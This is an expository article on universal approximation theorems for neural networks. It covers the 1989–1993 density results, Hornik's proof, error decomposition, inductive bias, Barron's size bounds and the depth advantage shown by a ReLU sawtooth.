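# Universal approximation theorems and what neural networks learn in practice

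## What it means to represent, to train and to generalise

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many copies of one simple component, the unit. The numbers inside the network usually start out random, and a training program adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Such networks recognise images, translate text and write chatbots' answers.

A universal approximation theorem describes which functions a type of network can represent. It guarantees that for any continuous function (roughly, one whose graph has no jumps), some large enough network of that type comes as close as desired. The classic theorems date from 1989 to 1993 and concern networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Although they hold for nearly every choice of the function inside the units, a network's design may still matter, because the theorems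 don't establish whether training will find a network that approximates the function well, or whether a network that fits its training examples will be right about anything else.

### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network in the theory takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns one number. Up to the sign of the thresholds, Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, writes it as

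f(x) = Σ b_j · σ(w_j · x + t_j), where j runs from 1 to m.

Unit j multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get w_j · x, and adds a threshold t_j. It then applies the activation function σ, a fixed nonlinear function that is the same for all units. The network's output is the sum of the units' results, each multiplied by an output weight b_j. The number of units, m, is the width of the layer. With d inputs, each unit has d weights, one threshold and one output weight, so the network has m(d + 2) adjustable numbers, or parameters. For example, a network with 100 units and 10 inputs has 1,200 parameters.

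Two very common activation functions are the sigmoid and ReLU. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. ReLU, max(0, z), is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. Three ReLU units on a single input can form a tent. For example, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there. Adding tents of different heights side by side produces a zigzag line.

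A deeper network feeds the results of one layer into another layer of the same form, and depth is the number of layers. If every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next, the network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), or fully connected network. Without the nonlinearity, two layers compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to a single layer of the same kind, so a network of any depth could represent only straight lines and flat planes (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

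### Gradient descent

The designer fixes the activation function, the width and the depth beforehand. Training changes the weights and thresholds. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the examples, for instance the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct ones. Gradient descent, in the form that Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give for neural networks, replaces every weight w by

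w − η · ∂C/∂w,

where C is the loss, ∂C/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes when w alone changes, and η is a small positive number, the learning rate. Suppose that raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.02. The derivative is then about 2, and with η = 0.01 the update lowers that weight by 0.02. All weights move at once, and then the program computes new derivatives and repeats the step, often many thousands of times. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from the output back towards the input, yields all the derivatives in one sweep. Most programs estimate them from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is stochastic gradient descent.

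Because the method uses only local information, it can settle on weights that no small change improves, even when far better ones exist. Bandeira and colleagues count this among the good reasons why it is discouraged in classical numerical analysis. It became the field's standard method anyway, because it needs little computation on large datasets and a rough solution is often good enough.

The activation function also affects the derivatives, because the chain rule multiplies by the slope of σ at every unit along the way. If that slope is zero, as it is for a ReLU unit with a negative argument, the training example does not change the unit's incoming weights or threshold. Two activation functions can therefore represent functions equally well but behave quite differently in training.

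### Worst-case and average closeness

"As close as one likes" needs a measure of distance, and Hornik uses two. The uniform distance between two functions is the largest gap between them anywhere in a region of inputs. The average distance, usually the mean squared error, weights each gap by how often the input occurs. The two distances can be very different. If two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 are equal except on a stretch of length 0.001, where they differ by 1, their mean squared distance is 0.001 and their uniform distance is 1.

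A family of functions is a universal approximator, in the stricter, worst-case sense, if for every continuous function on a closed bounded region and every tolerance, it contains a member that differs from that function by no more than the tolerance anywhere in the region. No single network can approximate all these functions this closely, and a new target or a finer tolerance may require more units. The definition guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region. Trained networks are usually reported with average scores on test data, and as Zhao notes, a function may approximate well on average and still go wrong where inputs are very rare.

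### Three sources of error

In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a trained model into parts that have different causes and different cures. Write Err(f) for the average error of f on new data, and consider four functions:

- f_best, the function with the lowest possible error of all;
- f_family, the best function that the chosen network can represent;
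- f_data, the representable function that fits the available examples best;
- f_trained, the function that training actually delivers.

Then, because the intermediate terms cancel,

Err(f_trained) − Err(f_best) = (Err(f_family) − Err(f_best)) + (Err(f_data) − Err(f_family)) + (Err(f_trained) − Err(f_data)).

The three differences on the right, averaged over the random draw of examples, are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Approximation error comes from the limits of what the network can represent, estimation error from having finitely many examples, and optimisation error from not reaching the best fit to those examples.

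Bottou and Bousquet also describe how these errors change. A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but, in the classical account, raises the estimation error, because more of its members can fit the examples by chance. More examples lower the estimation error, and more computing time lowers the optimisation error. When computing time is the main constraint, optimising less precisely and using more examples can lower the total error. In their analysis, stochastic methods were the best at reducing error on new data, despite being the worst at minimising the training loss. The analysis assumed a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack, but dividing the error into these three terms does not require that assumption.

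Universal approximation theorems guarantee that adding units can make the approximation error small, but they don't address the other two error terms. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify the theorems the same way in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, though they call estimation error "statistical error". They add that analyses built around a class of functions often assume perfect training. The guarantees they present for all three terms together require a special design of parallel subnetworks and a modified gradient descent. Bandeira and colleagues write that universality "sheds little light on the success of deep learning".

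### Inductive bias

Estimation error exists because examples leave the answer open. Take the five points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The line y = x passes through all of them. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4),

whatever the number c, since the added product is zero at each of the five points. At x = 5 the line gives 5, the curve with c = 0.1 gives 17, and the curve with c = −0.1 gives −7. The data cannot choose between them. Most people would choose the line, and what makes them do so is an inductive bias.

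An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to choose one function over another when both fit the data. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. It also credits him with a proof that a learner without any such basis can do no better than memorise. Any learner that generalises therefore has a bias, but it may be the wrong one. If the five points came from the curve with c = 0.1, for example, preferring the line would be a mistake.

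We can build in the preference by allowing only straight lines, or by allowing polynomials of high degree and adding a penalty that grows with the power of x. The penalty still favours the line on these five points but allows a curve if later data require one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a similar example to argue for the penalty, which he calls a soft inductive bias, over the restriction. A preference for simple functions is called a simplicity bias. Neural networks can have inductive biases without an explicit penalty. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, trace biases to the pattern of connections and, separately, to other ingredients, including activation functions and optimisation algorithms.

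### Two senses of "architecture"

Hornik concluded in 1991 that "the multilayer feedforward architecture itself", rather than the specific activation function, gives networks their universal potential. By architecture he meant layered feedforward networks in general, and he was not comparing patterns of connections. He warned in the same paper that activation functions may not all perform equally well in a given learning problem.

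Today "architecture" usually refers to a choice among patterns by which units connect and share weights. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on machine learning for mathematical data, poses its central question as "given the data, which architecture?" Some authors also count the activation function as part of the architecture. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) defines an architecture as the list of layer sizes together with the activation function, and *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) groups the two because the designer typically sets both in advance. This broader definition is reasonable, but it makes Hornik's contrast between architecture and activation function impossible to state. Stating it requires keeping "architecture" for the connection pattern and naming the activation function separately.

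The fully connected network is the connection pattern with the fewest assumptions. Every input can influence every unit through its own weight, so Battaglia and colleagues describe the network's built-in bias as very weak.

A convolutional network applies the same small filter of weights, perhaps 3 × 3 pixels, at every position of an image. Each unit depends only on a small neighbourhood, and a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects the same edge anywhere else. On a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, a fully connected layer with as many units as pixels has 1,048,576 weights, while a single 3 × 3 filter has nine. Wilson describes the convolutional network as an MLP with some parameters removed and others forced to be equal, so a large enough MLP can represent any function that a convolutional network can.

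A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to update a fixed-size state from the previous state and the new input. Anything it retains about earlier inputs has to fit in that state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the classic recurrent network, adds gates that control what the state keeps and discards.

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence at once. At each position, it takes a weighted average over other positions, using attention weights computed from their content. It then passes the result through a small fully connected network, which contains the activation function. Attention by itself ignores order, so designers add a code for each position to the input.

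### What decides what a network learns

People give four main answers to this question: the architecture, the activation function, the data and the scale.

The case for architecture rests on the match between a network's pattern of connections and the structure of the data. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* even describes structural guarantees that "no amount of training data can supply". In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that architectures were much more flexible than this suggests. They trained MLPs, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers to infer a hidden rule about pictured objects from five examples. From random initial weights, accuracy ranged from 63.5% for the MLP to 71.7% for the convolutional network. After meta-learning, which tunes the initial weights and step sizes on many related tasks,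 it ranged only from 82.3% to 85.8%. Much of the apparent effect of architecture could therefore come from the starting point. However, all four architectures did badly on problems far from the ones used in meta-learning.

The classical theorems rule out the activation function as an obstacle to representation, but they don't establish how it affects training and inductive bias. Those effects have to be measured.

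The most emphatic case for data is *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a blog post by jbetker (2023), who then worked at OpenAI. After training many generative models, jbetker came to think that models trained long enough on the same data converge to the same behaviour, whatever their architecture or optimiser: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." The post reports an impression and contains no measurements. The claim also assumes "enough weights and training time", so it depends partly on scale. On the scale view, the amounts of parameters, data and computation matter more than design details. The main evidence for this view is the scaling law, a fitted formula for how the loss falls as those amounts grow.

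These answers are hard to tell apart by looking at successful systems, because a new system usually differs from its predecessor in all four respects at once. Separating them takes a proof or an experiment that varies one and holds the others fixed. Even then, the change may affect what the network can represent, whether training succeeds, how well the result generalises, or only the resources required. A finding about one of these does not carry over to the rest.

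## Theorems of 1989 to 1993 on networks with one hidden layer

The classical universal approximation theorems all concern networks with one fully connected hidden layer of unlimited width, and differ only in the activation function.

In 1969 Minsky and Papert showed that a network without a hidden layer can represent only a narrow class of functions. By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers were doing well in many applications. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, asked whether these successes reflected a general capability or were "merely flukes, resulting from selective reporting and a fortuitous choice of problems".

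### Sigmoid-like activation functions, 1989

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, calls an activation function sigmoidal if it tends to 1 for large positive arguments and to 0 for large negative ones, even if it rises and falls in between. His main theorem is that for every continuous sigmoidal function σ, networks with one hidden layer of σ units are universal approximators, in the worst-case sense, on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1. Mathematicians say that these networks are dense in the continuous functions on the cube.

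Cybenko also treated classification, where the target jumps from one label to another at the border between two regions. A continuous network cannot reproduce a jump, so it must be wrong somewhere near the border. He proved that the total volume of the points where it is wrong can be made as small as one likes.

Hornik and his colleagues used "squashing functions", which also run from 0 to 1. Unlike Cybenko's functions, these can jump but cannot decrease, so neither result contains the other. Their theorem holds on any closed bounded region and includes the hard step function, which is 0 for negative arguments and 1 otherwise. In the same year, Funahashi independently published a third version for continuous, bounded and increasing activation functions.

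It is easy to see why such theorems hold when there is only one input. A sigmoid with a large input weight is almost a step. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.3))) is below 0.01 at x = 0.25 and above 0.99 at x = 0.35. Adding steps together makes a staircase, which can stay close to any continuous curve if its steps are small enough. Hornik and colleagues use the same idea to show that n units can fit any n points exactly. To pass through the values 5, 3 and 8 at x = 1, 2 and 3, one unit contributes 5 throughout, a second switches on between 1 and 2 and adds −2, and a third switches on between 2 and 3 and adds 5.

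Several inputs make the problem harder. A unit responds only to the weighted sum w · x, so over a plane of two inputs it forms an endless cliff, not a block that one could put down in a chosen spot. Hornik and colleagues get around this with cosines. They first let the network multiply the outputs of units before adding them up. For these networks the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a general criterion for approximation, gives universality with any continuous activation function that is not constant. They then choose the cosine and apply the identity

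cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b),

which turns every product back into a sum, so that the multiplications disappear. What remains is a sum of cosines of weighted sums, and on a bounded region a staircase of squashing functions can imitate each of those.

Hornik and colleagues concluded from this result that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. Having too few hidden units causes approximation error. "Inadequate learning" covers both estimation error and optimisation error, and their theorem cannot be used to distinguish the two.

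### Bounded activation functions, 1991

Two years later Hornik showed that the S shape was unnecessary. He proved one theorem for each of his two measures of distance:

- If σ is bounded and not constant, networks with one hidden layer can make the average error as small as desired. This holds for any probability distribution of the inputs, even one without limits such as the normal distribution, and for any target whose own average size is finite.
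- If σ is also continuous, the networks are universal approximators in the worst-case sense.

"Bounded" means that the values of σ stay between two fixed numbers. Sine and the bell curve e^(−z²) are both bounded, although neither resembles a switch.

Another theorem shows that the networks can approximate a target together with its first m derivatives if σ is bounded, not constant and has m continuous derivatives. This matters in robotics, for instance, where a movement has to be smooth. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, restates the theorem for any continuous bounded σ. That version is too strong, because a continuous σ can have kinks. A sum of units with kinks will generally have kinks too, and at a kink the network has no derivative to compare with the target's.

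ReLU is unbounded, so the 1991 theorems do not apply to it directly. According to Hornik's paper, however, it is enough for some combination of units to be bounded and not constant. For ReLU, max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) meets this condition because it rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Berzal uses the same difference, with the opposite sign, to apply Funahashi's theorem to ReLU.

### Hornik's proof

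The proof is by contradiction and follows a plan that Hornik adopted from Cybenko. Suppose that networks with activation function σ cannot approximate every continuous function on some closed bounded region. Adding two networks gives another network, and so does multiplying one by a number. The functions that these networks can approximate therefore behave like a plane through the origin of ordinary space. Because the plane does not fill the space, some direction is perpendicular to it, and the Hahn–Banach theorem is the counterpart of this fact for spaces of functions.

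In a space of continuous functions, a "direction" of this kind is a signed measure μ, which spreads positive and negative weight over the region of inputs. It may be as simple as +1 at one point and −1 at another. "Perpendicular" means that the weighted total of every network is zero, and in particular that of every single unit:

∫ σ(w · x + t) dμ(x) = 0 for all weights w and all thresholds t.

Cybenko calls σ discriminatory if no measure except zero satisfies this equation. The theorem now comes down to showing that σ is discriminatory.

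For a sigmoidal σ, Cybenko could increase the input weights so that each unit approached a step function. The equation then implies that μ gives zero total weight to every half-space (all the points on one side of a plane), and a short further argument gives μ = 0. A function that is merely bounded, such as sine, does not approach a step as the weights grow, so Hornik needed another argument.

He first reduces the problem to one dimension. Pick a direction u and project μ onto a line, so that each stretch of the line receives the total weight of all points x for which u · x lies in it. Call the result μ_u. The equation becomes

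∫ σ(λs − θ) dμ_u(s) = 0 for all λ and θ.

Setting λ = 0 makes σ a constant in this integral. Since σ is nonzero somewhere, the total weight of μ_u must be zero.

Next Hornik blurs μ_u with a bell curve, which turns it into an ordinary function h. The equation holds for every shift θ, so it also holds after the blurring. A change of variables then moves the stretching and shifting from σ to h:

∫ σ(s) · h(as − γ) ds = 0 for every a ≠ 0 and every γ.

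The Fourier transform of a function measures how much of each frequency the function contains. If h is not zero, it contains some nonzero frequency, and stretching h can move that frequency to any other nonzero value. Only frequency zero is missing from all the copies, because the total weight is zero. By a known theorem about such families, sums of stretched and shifted copies of h come arbitrarily close to every integrable function with total integral zero. So the integral of σ times any such function must be zero. One such function is a narrow bump at one place minus the same bump at another, so σ has the same average near any two places and must be constant. But Hornik assumed that σ is not constant, so h must be zero.

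The bell curve contains every frequency, so blurring with it erases nothing, and if h is zero then μ_u is also zero. This holds for every direction u. The Fourier transform of μ at u depends only on μ_u, so it is zero everywhere, and therefore μ is zero. This is a contradiction, because the μ supplied by the Hahn–Banach theorem is nonzero.

Boundedness keeps the integrals finite, and the proof uses the assumption that σ is not constant in only one step. An argument this general does not construct a network, so it does not give the weights or the number of units needed.

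### Every activation function except polynomials, 1993

Hornik left open whether σ had to be continuous for the worst-case result. Requiring σ to be bounded was clearly too strict, since he knew of unbounded functions that work, such as the exponential. He also knew that polynomials fail. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved that polynomials are the only reasonable functions that fail.

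Their theorem applies to any σ that is bounded on every bounded interval and has few enough jumps that the closure of the set of jumps has length zero. For such a σ, networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators if and only if σ is not a polynomial. A polynomial altered at a few isolated points still counts as a polynomial here. The following table shows what the theorems guarantee about the worst-case error for five activation functions.

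| Activation function | 1989, sigmoid-like | 1991, bounded and continuous | 1993, not a polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | universal | universal | universal |
| Hard step | universal | does not apply | universal |
| Sine | does not apply | universal | universal |
| ReLU | after combining two units | after combining two units | universal |
| z² | does not apply | does not apply | not universal |

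The proof is also more concrete than Hornik's. It first reduces the problem to approximating functions of one variable. This is enough because functions that each depend on one weighted sum of the inputs can be added together to approximate any continuous function of several inputs. For example, xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², and each square depends on only one weighted sum.

Suppose first that σ is smooth. The expression

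[σ((w + h)x + t) − σ(wx + t)] / h

is a network with two units, whose output weights are 1/h and −1/h. As h shrinks, the network approaches the derivative of σ(wx + t) with respect to the weight w, which is x · σ′(wx + t). Differentiating k times in the same way gives x^k · σ^(k)(wx + t), where σ^(k) is the k-th derivative of σ. Now set w = 0. What is left is x^k multiplied by the fixed number σ^(k)(t). If σ is not a polynomial, then for every k there is some threshold t at which this number is not zero, and dividing by it leaves x^k alone. The networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and hence every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed interval.

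For an activation function with kinks or jumps, Leshno and colleagues smooth it first. They take a weighted average of shifted copies,

(σ ∗ φ)(x) = ∫ σ(x − y) φ(y) dy,

where φ is a smooth bump that is zero outside some interval. This operation is called convolution. Replacing the integral by a sum over many closely spaced values of y gives Σ σ(x − y_i) φ(y_i) Δy, which is again a network: every input weight is 1 and the thresholds are −y_i. Anything that networks of smoothed units can approximate, networks of the original units can approximate too.

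Smoothing a nonpolynomial σ with a bump φ might produce a polynomial, but Leshno and colleagues show that for at least one φ it does not. If every φ produced a polynomial, the degrees of these polynomials would all be below some common limit, and σ itself would have to be a polynomial.

### Three tanh units that imitate x²

The differentiation step is explicit enough to carry out by hand. Take σ = tanh, a rescaled sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, with threshold 0.5. Approximating a second derivative takes three units, with input weights 0.1, 0 and −0.1:

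f(x) = [tanh(0.5 + 0.1x) − 2·tanh(0.5) + tanh(0.5 − 0.1x)] / (0.1² · tanh″(0.5)).

The second derivative tanh″(0.5) is about −0.727, so the output weights are about −138, 275 and −138. At x = 0 the bracket is zero, so f is exactly 0. At x = 0.5 the network gives about 0.2497 instead of 0.25, and at x = 1 about 0.9955 instead of 1.

Reducing the input weights from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the error at x = 1 about a hundred times smaller, roughly 0.000045. The output weights become a hundred times larger, about −13,800 and 27,500, but the number of units stays at three. More generally, *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) proves that, for n inputs, (n + d choose d) hidden units can approximate any polynomial of degree d to any tolerance. For one input and degree 2, this formula gives three units.

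The example also illustrates the restriction to a bounded region. At x = 10, the same three units with weights of ±0.1 give about 66, while x² is 100. For larger x, the output levels off near 127, but x² keeps growing.

Such a network subtracts nearly equal numbers and magnifies the small difference. The proof gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find such weights, and other weights can work too. The 2020 paper also includes proofs that the networks remain universal if all output weights must be smaller than some fixed size, however small, or if the input weights are drawn at random from a suitable range and never changed. The first result is plausible because 138 copies of a unit with output weight −1 have the same effect as one unit with output weight −138. Keeping output weights small may therefore require more units.

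### Why a squared activation fails on x³

Let σ(z) = z². Each unit computes (wx + t)², which is a quadratic in x. A sum of quadratics is a quadratic, so the network's output has the form q(x) = ax² + bx + c no matter how wide the layer is.

How close can such a function come to x³ on the interval from −1 to 1? Let e(x) = x³ − q(x) be the error, and consider the combination

e(1) − 2·e(½) + 2·e(−½) − e(−1).

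Every quadratic contributes zero to the combination, because the constants, the terms in x and the terms in x² all cancel. The cube contributes 1 − ¼ − ¼ + 1 = 1.5, so the combination equals 1.5 for every choice of weights. If the error were smaller than 0.25 everywhere, the combination would be smaller than (1 + 2 + 2 + 1) × 0.25 = 1.5, which is impossible. So the largest error is at least 0.25.

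Two units already reach that limit, so adding more would not reduce the error. The network 0.1875(x + 1)² − 0.1875(x − 1)² equals 0.75x, and its largest distance from x³ on the interval is exactly 0.25.

The weights 1, −2, 2 and −1 at the points 1, ½, −½ and −1 form a signed measure of the kind in Hornik's proof. The integral of every squared unit against this measure is zero, but the integral of x³ is not. Hornik proved that if the activation function is bounded and nonconstant, no nonzero signed measure integrates every unit to zero.

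Polynomial activation functions are the one exception because a layer of polynomial units can never exceed the degree of its activation function. The proof for all other activation functions relies on Weierstrass's theorem, which needs polynomials of every degree. Adding a fixed number of layers raises the limit on degree but does not remove it. Two layers of squaring units stop at degree 4 and three at degree 8. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, for every fixed depth, networks of that depth are universal if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

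### What the thresholds do

The theorem is false without thresholds. Leshno and colleagues show this with sine, which is continuous, bounded and not a polynomial. Without thresholds, every unit computes sin(w · x). Since sin(−z) = −sin(z), each unit is an odd function, and so is any weighted sum of units. The network therefore cannot approximate an even function such as cos(x) on the interval from −1 to 1. Every odd function is 0 at x = 0, where the cosine is 1, so the error there is at least 1. With a threshold, a single unit can compute the cosine exactly, because sin(x + π/2) = cos(x).

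To obtain x^k, the proof needs a threshold t at which the k-th derivative of σ is not zero. Without thresholds, t is always 0, where all the even derivatives of sine are zero, so only the odd powers remain. The tanh example fails in the same way, because with threshold 0 instead of 0.5 the three terms in the bracket are tanh(0.1x), 0 and −tanh(0.1x), which cancel. The limitation is different for ReLU, where a layer of any width with one input and no thresholds produces only two straight lines that meet at x = 0.

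Some activation functions work without a threshold. For the exponential, e^(wx + t) equals e^t · e^(wx), so a threshold only multiplies the unit's output by a positive number, which the output weight can already do.

### Testing Hornik's conclusion

Hornik's conclusion that universality comes from the layered architecture has held up well as a statement about density. The 1993 theorem extended it from bounded activation functions to nearly all those used in practice, including ReLU. Networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU or sine activations can approximate the same continuous functions.

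As Hornik pointed out, the polynomials show that the choice of activation function matters to some extent. But polynomial activation functions prevent universality only in networks that have a fixed number of layers and add the outputs of their units without multiplying them. Two squaring units can multiply two numbers, by the identity for xy above, so networks that may have any number of layers can build polynomials of any degree from squares and are universal. The 1989 networks that multiply the outputs of their units are universal with any continuous nonconstant activation function, including polynomials.

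A poor connection pattern, however, can prevent universal approximation with any activation function. If there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and each hidden unit connects to only one of them, the network computes g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), whatever σ is. The sum of its values at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a square therefore always equals the sum at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the product x₁x₂ these sums are 2 and −2, so the network is wrong by at least 1 at some corner, no better than a network that always outputs 0. Leshno and colleagues give the exact condition for nonpolynomial activation functions: a restricted set of weight directions suffices if and only if no nonzero homogeneous polynomial vanishes on all of them. This supports Hornik's emphasis on architecture, but it also shows that a feedforward architecture is not enough unless its units can combine the inputs.

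Leshno and colleagues remark that for functions of one variable, a network with a suitable continuous activation function σ needs only a single unit. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* describes how to build such a σ. Each polynomial with rational coefficients gets its own interval from 2i to 2i + 1, and straight lines join the pieces. To approximate a function on the interval from 0 to 1, one finds a polynomial close to it and shifts the input to that polynomial's interval. The universality therefore comes from the activation function, which already contains the approximations. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* adds that no practical algorithm could find the right weights for this σ.

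Density is also a yes-or-no property, so two activation functions can both have it and still need output weights of very different sizes. The function σ(z) = z² + 0.001·sin(z) is not a polynomial, so by the theorem of 1993 its networks can approximate any continuous function. The squares alone leave an error of at least 0.25 on x³, so to reach an error of 0.1, the sine terms must contribute at least 0.15 somewhere. Each sine term is at most 0.001 in size, so the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at least 150. If the coefficient is 0.000001 instead of 0.001, they must add up to at least 150,000. If it is zero, the error cannot fall below 0.25. The first two functions meet the theorem's condition, as tanh does, and only the third fails it.

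Differences like these are one reason Hornik warned of unequal performance in practice. He listed redundancy and computational efficiency among the things his theorems leave out. Cybenko was more pessimistic about network size, suspecting that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

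## How large the network must be

The theorems of 1989 to 1993 allow the hidden layer to grow without limit, but a real network has a fixed number of units. The size it needs for a given accuracy depends on the target function, the depth, the activation function and the precision of the weights.

### The cost of tiling

The most direct way to approximate a function is to divide the region of inputs into cells and store the function's value at the centre of each. Suppose the function has d inputs between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. A grid with spacing 0.1 keeps the error at or below 0.05, because no point is more than 0.05 from the centre of its cell in any input. The grid has 10 cells for one input, 100 for two and 10^10 for ten. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, or 1,024 for ten inputs. This exponential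 growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality.

Zhao calls the construction essentially a lookup table, but no network with limited-precision weights can do much better for this class of targets. A permitted target can have a small pyramid in each of the 10^10 cells, 0.05 high at the centre and zero at the walls. Each pyramid can point up or down, so there are 2^(10^10) such targets. Any two differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so no single function can be closer than 0.05 to both. To get below that error on all of them, a network therefore needs at least 2^(10^10) different settings of its parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, that requires more than 300 million parameters, whatever the architecture and activation function.

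The bound no longer applies if the targets come from a smaller class, or if the weights may have unlimited precision.

### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, restricted the targets by means of their Fourier transforms. Write the target as a combination of waves,

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) F(ω) dω,

where the vector ω gives a wave's direction and how fast it oscillates. Barron measured the difficulty of f by

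C = ∫ |ω| · |F(ω)| dω,

which adds up the sizes of all the waves, each multiplied by its frequency. For the single wave cos(a · x), C is the length of a, so a wave that oscillates twice as fast is twice as difficult.

The theorem covers every function with finite C, every sigmoidal activation function and every probability distribution of inputs within a distance r of the origin. For every n, some network with one hidden layer of n units, plus a constant, has a mean squared error of at most

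(2rC)² / n.

Using ten times as many units lowers this bound by a factor of ten, whether the network has ten inputs or a thousand. The difference of two ReLU units can be sigmoidal, so a network with 2n ReLU units satisfies the same bound.

The proof treats the target as an average over infinitely many units. Each wave varies along only one direction, so it can be built from steps along that direction. Over a length of 2r, a wave with frequency ω rises and falls by a total of at most 2r|ω| times its amplitude, and the heights of the steps for all waves together add up to at most 2rC. Apart from the constant f(0), the target is therefore an average of single steps, each of height 2rC or −2rC. The proof then draws n of these steps at random and averages them. The result is correct on average, and its variance is at most (2rC)²/n, because averaging n independent draws divides the variance by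 n. At least one sample of n steps must have a squared error no larger than the average, and that sample is the network. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population it is drawn from.

Older methods, such as expansions in polynomials or in a fixed list of waves, choose n functions beforehand and adjust only their output weights. Barron proved that no n fixed functions can bring the squared error below the order of (1/n)^(2/d) for all targets with a given C. With ten inputs, reducing this bound tenfold takes 100,000 times as many functions. This is because the number of waves with the same frequency but different directions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a fixed list has to leave most of them out. Training a network can point its units in the directions that the target uses.

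The bound can still depend on the number of inputs, d, through C. This dependence is mild for the bell-shaped function e^(−π|x|²). Zhao calculated that its C is at most √(2πd), so within distance 1 of the origin the bound becomes 8πd/n. A mean squared error of 0.01 then takes at most about 25,000 units with 10 inputs and 250,000 with 100. On a cube the radius also grows with d, because the corners of the unit cube lie √d/2 from its centre. C can be much larger for other functions. When functions are added together, their values of C can add too, so a target with an independent bump in each of 10^10 cells may have a C up to 10^10 times that of one bump. Barron warned that C is often exponentially large in d, and that having enough bounded derivatives makes it finite but not necessarily moderate. When C is exponentially large, so is the network size the theorem allows, though the guarantees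 for fixed functions are even worse.

Barron also considered how large a network should be when there are only N examples. For the network that fits them best, with a suitable penalty on complexity, the total error is at most a constant times

C²/n + (nd/N) · log N.

More units reduce the first term, the approximation error, but increase the second, the estimation error. The sum is smallest when n is roughly C·√(N/(d log N)). For C = 8, ten inputs and a million examples, this is about 680 units, ignoring constant factors. The calculation assumes that training finds the best fit, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably does so in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

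### The sawtooth

Barron's networks have one hidden layer. For some functions, extra layers reduce the number of units enormously. The standard example starts with a tent made of two ReLU units:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The tent function T(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose a second copy of the tent takes T(x) as its input. T(x) passes through every value from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and again as x goes from ½ to 1, so the second copy traces a whole tent on each half. T(T(x)) therefore has two teeth and four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles both numbers. Ten copies give 512 teeth and 1,024 pieces, using 20 units in ten layers of two.

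With a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit can bend the graph at only one point, so n units give at most n + 1 straight pieces. The ten-fold tent has 1,024 pieces, so reproducing it takes at least 1,023 units. An approximation that differs from the tent by less than ½ everywhere also needs at least 1,023 units. The tent alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,025 evenly spaced points, so the approximation has to cross the height ½ at least 1,024 times, and each straight piece can cross it at most once.

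| Copies of the tent | Units in the deep network | Straight pieces | Least number of units with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

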